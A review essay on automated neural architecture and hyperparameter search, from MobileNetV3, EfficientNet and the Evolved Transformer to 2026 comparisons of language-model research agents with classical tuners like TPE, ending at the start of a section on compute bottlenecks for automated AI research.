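MobileNetV3, a Google design from 2019, is probably the clearest success. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) compares it with MobileNetV2, the leading human design, and with MnasNet-A1, which came from an earlier search. The paper measures how long each takes to process one image on a Pixel 1 phone.

| Network | Designed by | ImageNet accuracy | Multiply-adds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
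| MobileNetV2 | People | 72.0% | 300 million | 64 ms |
| MnasNet-A1 | Search | 75.2% | 315 million | 71 ms |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Search, then people | 75.2% | 219 million | 51 ms |

The MobileNetV3 team started with MnasNet-A1 and trimmed it with a second program, NetAdapt, which changes the network a little at a time:

1. Generate several smaller versions of the current network, each faster by at least 1% of the original running time.
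2. Train each version for 10,000 steps, reusing the old weights where they still fit.
3. Keep the version that loses the least accuracy per millisecond saved.
4. Repeat until the network is fast enough, then train it from scratch.

*NetAdapt* (2018) had already reported that MobileNetV2 ran 1.2 times as fast with this method as with the usual one, which shrinks every layer by the same factor.

The first search gained 3.2 points of accuracy over MobileNetV2 but made the network 7 ms slower. The later steps removed 20 ms without lowering the accuracy, and engineers made nearly half of that saving by hand. They saved 7 ms by rearranging the last few layers and 2 ms by halving the number of filters in the first layer. The search could not have made either change, because both lay outside its search space. The engineers also designed a new activation function, the function a network applies to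 each unit's output. It raised accuracy by 0.7 points over the standard choice, ReLU, and added about 1 ms.

For a smaller version of the network, the team ran a new search with the reward

accuracy × (running time / target time)^w

The MnasNet search had used w = −0.07, which means a network that takes twice as long to run needs about 5% higher accuracy, in relative terms, to earn the same reward. The team noticed that accuracy rises much more steeply with running time in small networks than in large ones, so it changed w to −0.15, which raises the requirement to about 11%. The final network reached 67.4% accuracy in 15.8 ms, compared with 64.9% in 20.3 ms for the small MnasNet and 60.8% in 16.6 ms for a shrunken MobileNetV2.

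Automated search was unusually well suited to designing networks that run fast on a given device. *Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search* (2020) attributes the method's popularity in this area to the difficulty engineers have in predicting how fast a design will run on a particular chip. A program can time a network without training it, and the measurement is much less noisy than an accuracy score. The problem also recurs with each new chip, so a method that works once gets reused. Once-for-All later made one round of training serve many devices.

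### EfficientNet and its human rivals

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used search only to design a small network, then enlarged it with a formula. They searched the same space as MnasNet but put the number of operations in the reward instead of the running time, because they weren't targeting a particular device. The resulting network, B0, reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations per image. ResNet-50, a human design from 2015, reached 76.0% with 4.1 billion. Much of that reduction in operations came from B0's main building block, which people had designed for MobileNetV2.

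The formula enlarges the depth, the width and the image resolution together:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, where α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

Doubling a network's depth doubles the number of operations, while doubling its width or the input resolution quadruples it. Tan and Le ran a small grid search on EfficientNet-B0 and found scaling factors of α = 1.2 for depth, β = 1.1 for width and γ = 1.15 for resolution. Each increase of φ by 1 multiplies all three dimensions by their factors, which roughly doubles the total number of operations. Tan and Le kept the same factors for every larger network because tuning them on a large network would have taken too much compute.

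The largest version of EfficientNet, B7, reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet. This equalled the best existing result, from an enlarged version of AmoebaNet, another machine-found design. B7 had 8.4 times fewer weights and ran 6.1 times as fast. EfficientNet's scaling formula also improved ResNet and the MobileNets, so part of EfficientNet's success did not depend on the search. Developers took up EfficientNet, and by 2021 they had made more than 4,000 copies of the public code for it and a related object detector, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021).

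Human designers caught up with EfficientNet within a year. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook (2020) used random sampling to find design rules rather than a single best network. They briefly trained hundreds of random networks, looked at what the good ones had in common, narrowed the space to match and repeated the process. Their final family, RegNet, follows the simple rule that layers widen roughly in proportion to depth. With similar training and operation counts, RegNets were more accurate than EfficientNets and up to five times as fast on graphics processors. EfficientNet was slower there because its search reward favoured networks with few operations, and its blocks do few operations but move a lot of data for each one.

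Liu, Mao and colleagues designed ConvNeXt without search (*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, 2022). They modernised ResNet-50 one step at a time, borrowing ideas from Transformers. A newer training recipe alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and their design changes brought it to 82.0%. The gain from the recipe was more than twice EfficientNet-B0's lead over ResNet-50, so comparing a new searched network with an old human-designed one can easily overstate the benefit of search.

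### The Transformer and the Evolved Transformer

Researchers at Google designed the Transformer by hand in 2017. It processes text with attention, an operation that gives each word information from the other words, weighted by relevance. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent, and Zoph and Le had used search to improve the recurrent cell just before the Transformer made such cells largely unnecessary. Neither their search space nor the NASNet space included attention, so no search strategy could have found the Transformer in them.

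*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) filled the first population of an evolutionary search with copies of the Transformer. According to Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019), this anchored the search in a region already known to be good. The program also stopped training candidates that failed to pass performance hurdles, and more than 13,000 of about 15,000 failed the first. The search took 979 million training steps. Without hurdles, it would have taken an estimated 3.6 billion, about 3.7 times as many.

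David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le measured translation quality by BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The new design set a record of 29.8 for English to German. It also matched the large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and at a size suitable for phones it scored 0.7 points higher than the Transformer.

### What the search cost

The search became a standard example of wasteful computing after Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated its emissions at 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, or 284 tonnes. That is about five times what a car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. They put the price of the computation at between $0.9 million and $3.2 million on rented GPUs. To get these figures, they divided the 979 million steps by the 300,000 in a full training run, then multiplied by the 84 hours that the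 large Transformer takes on eight GPUs:

979,000,000 / 300,000 × 84 ≈ 274,120 hours

But the search had trained small models. Patterson and colleagues, who included the three designers of the Evolved Transformer, reported that the search used 200 of Google's TPU chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Model size explains a factor of 18.7, and more efficient chips and data centres explain the remaining factor of about 4.7. Patterson and colleagues admitted that the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered through the original paper.

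The correction applies only to the GPU estimate. Strubell and colleagues had also estimated TPU time from the training time of a smaller model, getting 32,623 hours at a price of $44,000 to $147,000. Running 200 chips for 6.8 days comes to 32,640 hours, almost the same.

Whether the search was worthwhile depends on how often people use its result. Google built its Meena chatbot on the Evolved Transformer, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this one use saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. Their figure implies that Meena would have needed 50% more energy with an ordinary Transformer. On translation, they measured an energy saving of only 25%. At that rate, using the Evolved Transformer for Meena would have saved about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

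A later search for a better Transformer used much less computation. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) applied a method like DARTS, at about $1,250 per search. The design it found scored slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons.

### Few changes to the Transformer carry over

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), by a group mostly from Google, rebuilt dozens of published Transformer variants in one codebase and trained them all with the same hyperparameters. Most did not meaningfully improve on the ordinary Transformer. Those that helped were usually small changes, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or had originally come from that same codebase.

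The Evolved Transformer was among the variants that disappointed. On English-to-German translation, the task used in the original search, it scored 26.58 BLEU against the ordinary Transformer's 26.62. Its loss after pretraining was worse, at 1.863 against 1.838. It used 11% fewer operations per step but ran 12% fewer steps per second. After fine-tuning, it did better than the ordinary Transformer on two tasks and much worse on a third, summarising news articles.

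This may be partly because the ordinary Transformer had improved since the search. The baseline included two later changes, to the position of a normalisation step and to how the model represents word order. The fixed hyperparameters may also have held some variants back. Narang and colleagues checked this for one human design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

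### Primer

Google's next search, described in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), built programs from basic mathematical operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. It could build attention from these operations, but attention was not supplied as a ready-made one. This space is much harder to search than the DARTS one. Of random programs as long as the Transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the team had to start the search with copies of the Transformer.

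Each candidate was to get the lowest perplexity it could from 24 hours on a TPU. A change that made each step slower could still win if the model learned enough more per step, and the most useful changes turned out to be of this kind. Two shortcuts kept the search affordable:

- stopping the weaker half of the candidates at each of a series of hurdles, which saved a factor of 6.25;
- training for at most 7 hours instead of 24, which saved another factor of 3.43.

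Together they cut the average evaluation to 1.1 hours. With about 25,000 candidates, the search took about 27,500 TPU-hours, or 1,150 TPU-days, before the team retrained the top 100. Evaluating every candidate for the full 24 hours would have taken 600,000 TPU-hours.

The winning program contained many changes, including some with no effect, such as multiplying a set of values by −1.12. The team tested the changes separately and found that two of them explained most of the gain. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function. The other gives the attention mechanism a small convolution that mixes information from neighbouring words. Adding both to an existing Transformer takes a few lines of code.

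*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) lists speed-ups over the original Transformer of about 1.3 times for the Evolved Transformer and 4.2 times for Primer. The Primer figure comes from a model with 500 million weights, compared with Google's T5 architecture. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the compute of a model similar to GPT-3. The search that found Primer used models with 35 million weights, and So and colleagues showed that the gain held at these much larger sizes and reproduced it in three codebases.

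An independent test of the squared ReLU found a smaller benefit. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 newer changes with a modern baseline at 1.2 billion weights. The squared ReLU raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of changes tested. At 3 billion weights, it gained 0.9 points in a single run. Their baseline already had SwiGLU, a better activation function that people designed in 2020, so there was less to gain. They did not test Primer's convolution. NVIDIA had already chosen the squared ReLU for its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024.

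Only two of the 19 changes passed the strict test at 1.2 billion weights, and one of those two made training fail at 3 billion, with three different seeds. The seven most promising changes that completed training at both sizes also ranked differently at each size, with a rank correlation of −0.27. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from single runs of only seven changes, but it gives little support for expecting the best change at one size to be the best at the next.

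### AutoML-Zero and the Lion optimiser

*AutoML-Zero* started with empty programs. On simple artificial tasks, evolution built neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard training method. When evolution started from an existing algorithm, it added techniques suited to the task. It added something like dropout, which randomly disables units to reduce overfitting, when there was too little data, and a learning rate that decreased over time when training had to be fast. These rediscoveries are impressive, but people had already been using all of these methods for years.

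A related search did produce something new. A team at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). The team searched for an optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights. It started the search from a version of Adam, the usual optimiser, spent about 3,000 TPU-days and simplified the winning program by hand. The result is Lion:

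change = −η × sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

Here g is the current slope for a weight, m is a running average of past slopes, η is the learning rate and β₁ sets how much the past slopes count. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

Lion cut the compute needed to train image generators by a factor of up to 2.3 and did as well as Adam or better on language models. Its developers also report cases in which the improvement was small or not statistically significant. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads. A second evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), independently arrived at a sign-based rule. That rule kept some of Adam's other features, and the search judged candidates on runs of only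 500 steps.

Language-model developers mostly stayed with Adam. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned Adam and about ten rivals, including Lion, with equal care. The rivals' advantage over Adam was smaller than their inventors had reported, and in models with 1.2 billion weights the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

### Language models since 2024

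Recent searches for language models, like earlier searches for phone models, look for designs that run fast on given hardware. They usually start from a trained model, so each candidate needs little or no further training.

NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (Bercovich and colleagues, 2024) shrinks a trained model. People choose the parent model and list the allowed replacements for each layer, such as a smaller attention block, a narrower feed-forward block or nothing at all. For Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, this gave 54 combinations for each of 80 layers, or about 10¹³⁸ possible models. The program trains every replacement block to imitate the original, scores it by swapping it alone into the parent, and measures its speed and memory use. A standard optimisation routine then picks the combination with the best total score that fits the hardware limits. Adding up the scores assumes that the swaps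 barely affect one another. When they do interact, some further training of the assembled model repairs much of the damage. The resulting model had 51 billion weights, ran 2.17 times as fast as its parent and kept 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. In 2025 NVIDIA used the method to reduce a 405-billion-weight model to 253 billion weights, and released it as Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, replaces most of a model's full attention layers, which slow down on long texts, with linear attention. Researchers had already invented several forms of this faster substitute. The team kept the feed-forward weights of a trained Qwen2.5 model frozen and used a search to find which layers most needed full attention. Keeping full attention in those layers worked better than spacing it evenly through the model. People then compared the existing forms of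 linear attention and designed a new one, and a second search set its dimensions to suit the hardware. The version with 2 billion weights kept full attention in only two of its 28 layers. It generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as comparable models, with similar or better accuracy. Most of that speed comes from linear attention, while the search limited the loss of accuracy.

Liquid AI, a company founded by MIT researchers, let its search vary more of the design. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024) starts with a human-defined family of building blocks that covers attention, recurrence and convolution, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the blocks, their order, and which of them share parts. Some of the resulting models needed up to 90% less memory than a Transformer to store information about earlier text. For its LFM2 models of 2025, the company timed candidates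 on a phone processor and judged their quality with its own set of language tests. The search produced a simple design. In the smaller models, ten of the 16 blocks are short convolutions and six are attention, and these models run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as others of their size.

The companies compare these models with their parent models or competitors' models. They do not report how well random choices from the same options would have done at equal compute, so the headline figures do not give a compute multiplier.

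### Routine tuning and tabular data

Automated tuning has spread most widely in less visible work on tables of business or scientific data. Models for such data often train in seconds or minutes, so a program can try hundreds of configurations overnight. Free tools such as Optuna make this easy to set up. Language researchers were slower to adopt automated tuning. Strubell and colleagues counted 123 small grid searches, with 4,789 training jobs and 9,998 GPU-days, in the development of one language-processing system. They noted that their field rarely used the available packages for random or Bayesian search. For tables, complete AutoML systems can compete with specialists. Erickson and colleagues (2020) reported in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that their program beat 99% of the human entrants in two public data-science contests after four hours of training. It did so mainly by combining the predictions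 of many models, and it searched little for the best settings of any one model.

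## 2023 to 2026: language models against classical search

TPE and the other classical methods start a search without any information about how neural networks behave. A language model was trained on research papers, code and forum discussions that cover the subject, so it may propose a sensible learning rate before the first run. Around 2023, researchers began giving language models the record of past runs and asking them for the next configuration. A model that can also edit the training code is not confined to a search space, because it can write an operation that nobody listed in advance.

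*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes such a model as a policy π(cₜ | Hₜ₋₁), a rule that chooses configuration cₜ given the history Hₜ₋₁ of earlier runs. Under this description, the model does the same job as Bayesian optimisation. The paper argues that a model that only adjusts numbers in a fixed architecture offers little beyond classical tools.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

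The best-known system of this kind came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, released a small language model's training code in a form that an AI agent can experiment on overnight. Three files matter. One prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent must leave it alone. Another contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The loop, as Data Science Dojo describes it, is short:

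1. The agent reads the instructions and all the training code, about 630 lines.
2. It decides on a change and edits the code.
3. The new code trains a model for five minutes on one GPU.
4. The agent reads the validation score and the peak memory use.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Then it starts again.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Five-minute runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. As in the search that produced Primer, each run is limited by time rather than training steps. The result therefore depends on the hardware, because a different processor fits a different amount of training into five minutes.

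Step 5 is close to the local search that did well on the benchmark tables, except that a language model picks the neighbour to try. A lucky run can mislead it as easily as it can mislead local search.

Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements (Kahn 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Together, the improvements cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Schmid notes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that Karpathy had already tuned this code well, but that the experiment was not a controlled study. A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project on training a similar model quickly. The agent tuned settings and also wrote new architecture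 code, including an extra skip connection that helped. A tuning program could not have written that code, though some of the credit belongs to the people whose project the agent consulted.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that the old neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can access the internet. Neither side had a comparison of the two approaches at equal compute.

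### Nine methods on the same task

In March 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues made that comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, turning Karpathy's task into an ordinary tuning problem. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training script by finding the constants written in capital letters. These included the depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates. The researchers set a range for each hyperparameter. Every search had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and was repeated with three seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's default settings.

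Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, SMAC and the evolutionary method CMA-ES. Another four relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model in place of the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation. The other two were agents, one restricted to the 14 hyperparameters and one that rewrote the code, as Karpathy's does. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main experiments used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, and the researchers repeated some with stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

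| Method | Runs per search | Out of memory | Best bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | – | – | 0.991 |
| Agent, 14 hyperparameters, Qwen | 289 | 1% | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 629 | 61% | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 |
| Random search | 568 | 56% | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 496 | 48% | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen | 324 | 12% | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
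| CMA-ES | 336 | 16% | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| SMAC | 431 | 36% | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 302 | 5% | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 317 | 11% | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur, Qwen | 334 | 15% | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 340 | 17% | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

TPE improved on the default by almost four times as much as random search did. The agent restricted to the 14 hyperparameters barely improved on the default. Its average step from one configuration to the next was about a seventh of TPE's, so it spent the day testing similar configurations.

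Letting the agent edit the code helped a great deal. With Qwen it still lagged, and the classical methods found an equally good configuration about four times as fast. With Opus 4.6 it finished 0.0002 behind TPE. That gap is about a tenth of the variation between seeds, and three searches each are too few to tell the two apart, though Ferreira and colleagues count the result as falling short. The agent could change anything in the code and did about as well as TPE, a method from 2011 that could change only 14 numbers. TPE had some human help that the agent lacked, since people had set sensible ranges for those numbers.

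### Running out of memory

Many configurations crash because the model does not fit in the GPU's memory. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these crashes matters more than trying a diverse set of configurations. LLAMBO had high crash rates, about the same as random search, even though it had the record of past runs. The researchers take this as evidence that small and mid-sized language models fail to keep track of a search.

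The evidence for both claims is mixed. A crash took less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full runs in its 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE. Lost time therefore cannot explain much of the gap in their results. SMAC crashed in 36% of its runs but came close to TPE, and the restricted agent finished last despite almost never crashing. The Optuna version of LLAMBO, which had the highest crash rate, does not pass failed runs to the language model that predicts the scores, so that model could not learn from them.

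The pattern is clearer for agents that edit code. The crash rate fell from 19% with a Qwen model of 0.8 billion weights to 12% with one of 27 billion, 5% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash-Lite, a much weaker Gemini model, failed in around 90% of runs, mostly because it wrote code that did not work.

### Centaur: a language model as part-time adviser

CMA-ES samples configurations from a normal distribution, tests them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the better ones. The mean μ is the current best estimate, the step size σ sets how far from the mean it samples, and the covariance matrix C records which hyperparameters should change together.

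Centaur lets CMA-ES choose the configuration alone in about 70% of runs. In the rest, the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal, its mean (μ), step size (σ) and covariance matrix (C), the five best configurations so far and the last 20 runs. The model may substitute its own configuration, and nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates on the result as if it had proposed that configuration itself.

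In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and attention over long stretches of text in every layer. The language model rounded the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and raised one of the learning rates. The revised configuration got the best score so far in that search. CMA-ES could have found these three changes only by trial and error.

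The language model's overall contribution is less certain. In the search that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it chose 32% of the runs and produced 25% of the improvements, so its choices led to improvements less often than CMA-ES's. The Qwen versions of Centaur finished about level with TPE. Their clearest benefit was consistency. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 for Centaur with the larger Qwen model. With Opus 4.6, Centaur finished 0.0029 ahead of TPE. That difference is a little over two standard errors, with three searches for each method, so it is only suggestive evidence that Centaur is better.

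Past a certain point, letting the language model choose more of the runs made Centaur's results worse. With the larger Qwen model, Centaur reached 0.9746 when the model chose half of the runs and 0.9902 when it chose 80%, which was much worse than CMA-ES alone. With the smaller Qwen model, Centaur did best when the model chose only 10%. These figures come from two searches per setting, and the researchers did not repeat the test with Opus 4.6, for which a larger share might work better.

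The study covers one small task. The language models had no tools, so they could not look up papers or documentation as Karpathy's agent did. Qwen ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The 24 hours exclude the time the language models spent choosing what to try, which favours them. The classical methods did not use early stopping or results from earlier tasks. Anthropic's and Google's newer models are well ahead of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

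### An early lead that came from the default settings

Language models have a reputation for finding good configurations within a few runs. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) traced that early lead to a much simpler cause. They built an adviser around Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and compared it with classical methods on eight tabular data sets, with five seeds each. The task was to choose among four types of model and set their hyperparameters. The table gives the average accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for scoring.

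| Configurations tested | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Language-model adviser | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |

The adviser's first score came from a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees. Like earlier systems of this kind, the program tests its default before it consults the language model, so the score does not reflect the model's prior knowledge. The model's proposals together raised the cross-validation score by 0.40 percentage points and did not improve the test score.

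Rodrigues and colleagues then started random search from the same default. The adviser led by 0.20 points after two configurations, but its lead was gone by five, and random search was 0.37 points ahead by 12. Starting from a default is a simpler form of auto-sklearn's warm start, which used a library of past results. Ferreira and colleagues had avoided unequal starting points by giving every method Karpathy's settings to start from.

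On seven of the eight data sets, the choice of method hardly affected test accuracy, so no search could gain much. On the eighth, random search reached 82.4%, while the adviser reached 73.3%, about the same as the default. Throughout 40 attempts, the adviser kept proposing reasonable configurations close to the one it started with. The restricted agent in Ferreira and colleagues' study had failed in the same way.

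### Newer models with room to change the code

Later in 2026, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues) tested newer models on a wider task based on Karpathy's code. The task has nine targets, such as minimizing the number of weights or memory use, and a trained model counts only if it scores below 1.05 bits per byte and stays within limits on other resources. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes each. Six agent systems ran with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and again with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while TPE tuned a preset list of hyperparameters. The simplest system, Sequential Search, keeps one program and tries one change at a time, much as Karpathy's loop does. The agent results below are for Opus 5.

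| Target | Starting program | TPE | Sequential Search | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 15.2 million | 13.2 million |
| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.57 GiB | 0.37 GiB |
| Operations per training token | 239 million | 100 million | 57 million | 52 million |
| Time to reach the quality limit | 600 s | 510 s | 210 s | 210 s |

With Opus 5, every agent system beat TPE on all nine targets. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that TPE was too specialised for one kind of problem. A simpler explanation is that the largest savings lay outside TPE's search space. To reduce the number of weights, for example, agents stored one block of the network and applied it eight times, with a separate adjustment at each depth. No setting on TPE's list could do that. The result shows the value of rewriting the code, but it is little evidence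 of whether agents or TPE choose better among the same options. It also does not show that Opus 5 would beat TPE on the task Ferreira and colleagues set, where the aim was the lowest possible score. With GPT-6 Astra, two of the six systems ended with more weights than TPE had.

Comparisons between the agent systems are better evidence of how well they select experiments, because all of them could edit the code. Four systems using Opus 5 reduced the training time to 270 seconds, the quickest after 12 experiments and the slowest after 99. That is a compute multiplier of about 8 between systems built on the same language model. Sequential Search came second overall with both models, ahead of several much more complex designs.

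*Rehearse* (2026) isolates the choice of experiment more cleanly. It compares versions of Karpathy's loop that all use 30-minute runs and the same language model. The basic version generates one idea and tests it. Another generates several and tests the first, and it did about as well, improving the score by 6.9% after 100 experiments, against 7.1% for the basic version. The full system predicts which of several ideas will work best, tests that one and stores what it has learned. It improved the score by 8.9% after 30 experiments, more than the basic version did in 100. That implies a multiplier of at least 3.3, averaged over five seeds. On two other tasks the advantage took longer to appear.

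Short runs can still mislead these agents, as they could mislead Hyperband. Chen and colleagues retrained some of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. One reached in 30 minutes a score that took the starting program about 48 minutes. By the end of the hour, though, the starting program had the better score, 0.9295 against 0.9478 (lower is better). The agent had made the learning rate fall quickly, which suits a ten-minute run better than a longer one. A new search that used hour-long runs and could pick from all the ideas found earlier reached 0.9112 with the same number of weights as the starting program.

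### Language models that design architectures

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made the boldest claim for agents that design architectures. Agents in its system, ASI-Arch, proposed, coded and tested new forms of linear attention, the kind of layer that Jet-Nemotron also uses. They ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), and the paper reports 106 architectures that beat the state of the art. The baselines were human designs such as Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, so the result shows that the agents found good architectures but not that they chose experiments well.

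The paper also presents a "scaling law" for discovery, in which the number of successful architectures grows in proportion to the compute spent. Random search would produce the same linear growth. If 6% of the options in a space count as successes, 6% of random draws will succeed however long the search runs. A system that learned to choose better should find successes at an increasing rate, at least until it began to exhaust them.

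Jeong and colleagues ran more of the necessary controls for AgentNAS, the system that did best on eight of the ten varied tasks in NAS-Bench-360. It divides the work between a language model and an ordinary search:

1. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes up to eight architectures at a time, each with its own training settings. The program trains them for 30% of the planned time and reports back, for up to 160 architectures. The best becomes the seed.
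2. The language model cuts the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. This is the search space.
3. Regularised evolution searches that space with up to 160 more evaluations.

On seven further tasks, the language model did not initially know what the data represented, although it could inspect them. It correctly identified only one task, predicting the results of chess games from board positions. AgentNAS had an average error of 13.06% on these seven tasks, compared with 15.04% when the best of six older search methods was taken for each task. It had the best result on 11 of all 17 tasks.

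AgentNAS's 17 searches cost $988, with $220 spent on the language model and the rest on renting GPUs. The price was low partly because the chips were old. The searches took about 4,600 GPU-hours in total. The CIFAR-100 search took 285 GPU-hours, while GAEA DARTS, a weight-sharing method, took 9.5 on a different chip. AgentNAS found much better networks, with an error of 15.5% compared with 24.0% for GAEA DARTS, but it did not use less computation.

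Jeong and colleagues also replaced evolution with random search in the third step on six of the tasks, and each method did better on three. Random search did far better in these spaces than in einspace, an earlier and much freer space. On a task of sorting tiled pictures, its error was 11% after 160 draws, compared with 69% after 1,000 draws in einspace. The language model had already used 160 evaluations to find the seed, but the combined total was still less than a third of the number used in einspace. The language model had filled the space with good options, as experts had done for DARTS, and guided search again had little to add.

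No control removed the language model. When Jeong and colleagues replaced its seed with a standard published network, results were worse on four of the five tasks that ran, but the language model still designed the slots and alternatives around that network. They also checked whether better training settings explained the gains, by keeping the first architecture the model proposed and tuning only its training for 160 runs. On images projected onto a sphere, this cut the error from 77% to 68%, while changing the architecture as well cut it to 45%.

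The language model improved its designs quickly and then stalled. Over ten repeats, the ordinary evolutionary search in the third step significantly improved on the seed in three of the six tasks and had no reliable effect on the other three.

### Learning from small runs to configure large ones

Running a hundred experiments is easy when each takes five minutes, but impossible when each involves training a large language model. Guo and colleagues therefore limited their agent to between one and five runs and trained it beforehand on the results of smaller experiments. The tasks were to choose an architecture, the learning rate and batch size for pretraining, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the mixture of training data. Every result came from a stored table, as in the NAS benchmarks.

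The agent is a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. It first imitated worked examples that ended at the best configuration, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing well in every run and not just once. Guo and colleagues measure the outcome by regret:

regret = (best score − score found) / (best score − worst score)

A regret of 0 means the agent found the best configuration, and 1 means it found the worst. Before training, the model's average regret was 0.247. Imitation alone lowered this to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and the two together to 0.035. Larger models without this training, including OpenAI's GPT-5, did worse than the trained agent, as did random search and reusing the best settings from the smaller runs.

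In one example, the agent had to choose a learning rate for a model with 536 million weights. The untrained agent reasoned that more data calls for a higher rate and picked the highest available, 0.0055. The trained agent also considered that larger models need lower rates, and picked 0.00195. The final result improved by 0.67%, which shows that regret can make small differences look large.

Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times less GPU time than starting from scratch on each of 30 tasks. They tested far fewer than 30 and extrapolated to the rest. The saving comes from spreading the GPU time for the small experiments over many large ones, so someone with a single model to configure would gain much less. They did not compare the agent with formulas such as μP or the Step Law.

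## What the record says about automating AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, they will be able to do far more thinking than today's researchers, but they will still have to run their experiments on the processors that exist. Some forecasters still expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the improved systems find further improvements faster, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Sceptics expect this cycle to stall, because researchers find out what works by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Choosing better experiments would get more out of the same compute.

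### The compute bottleneck

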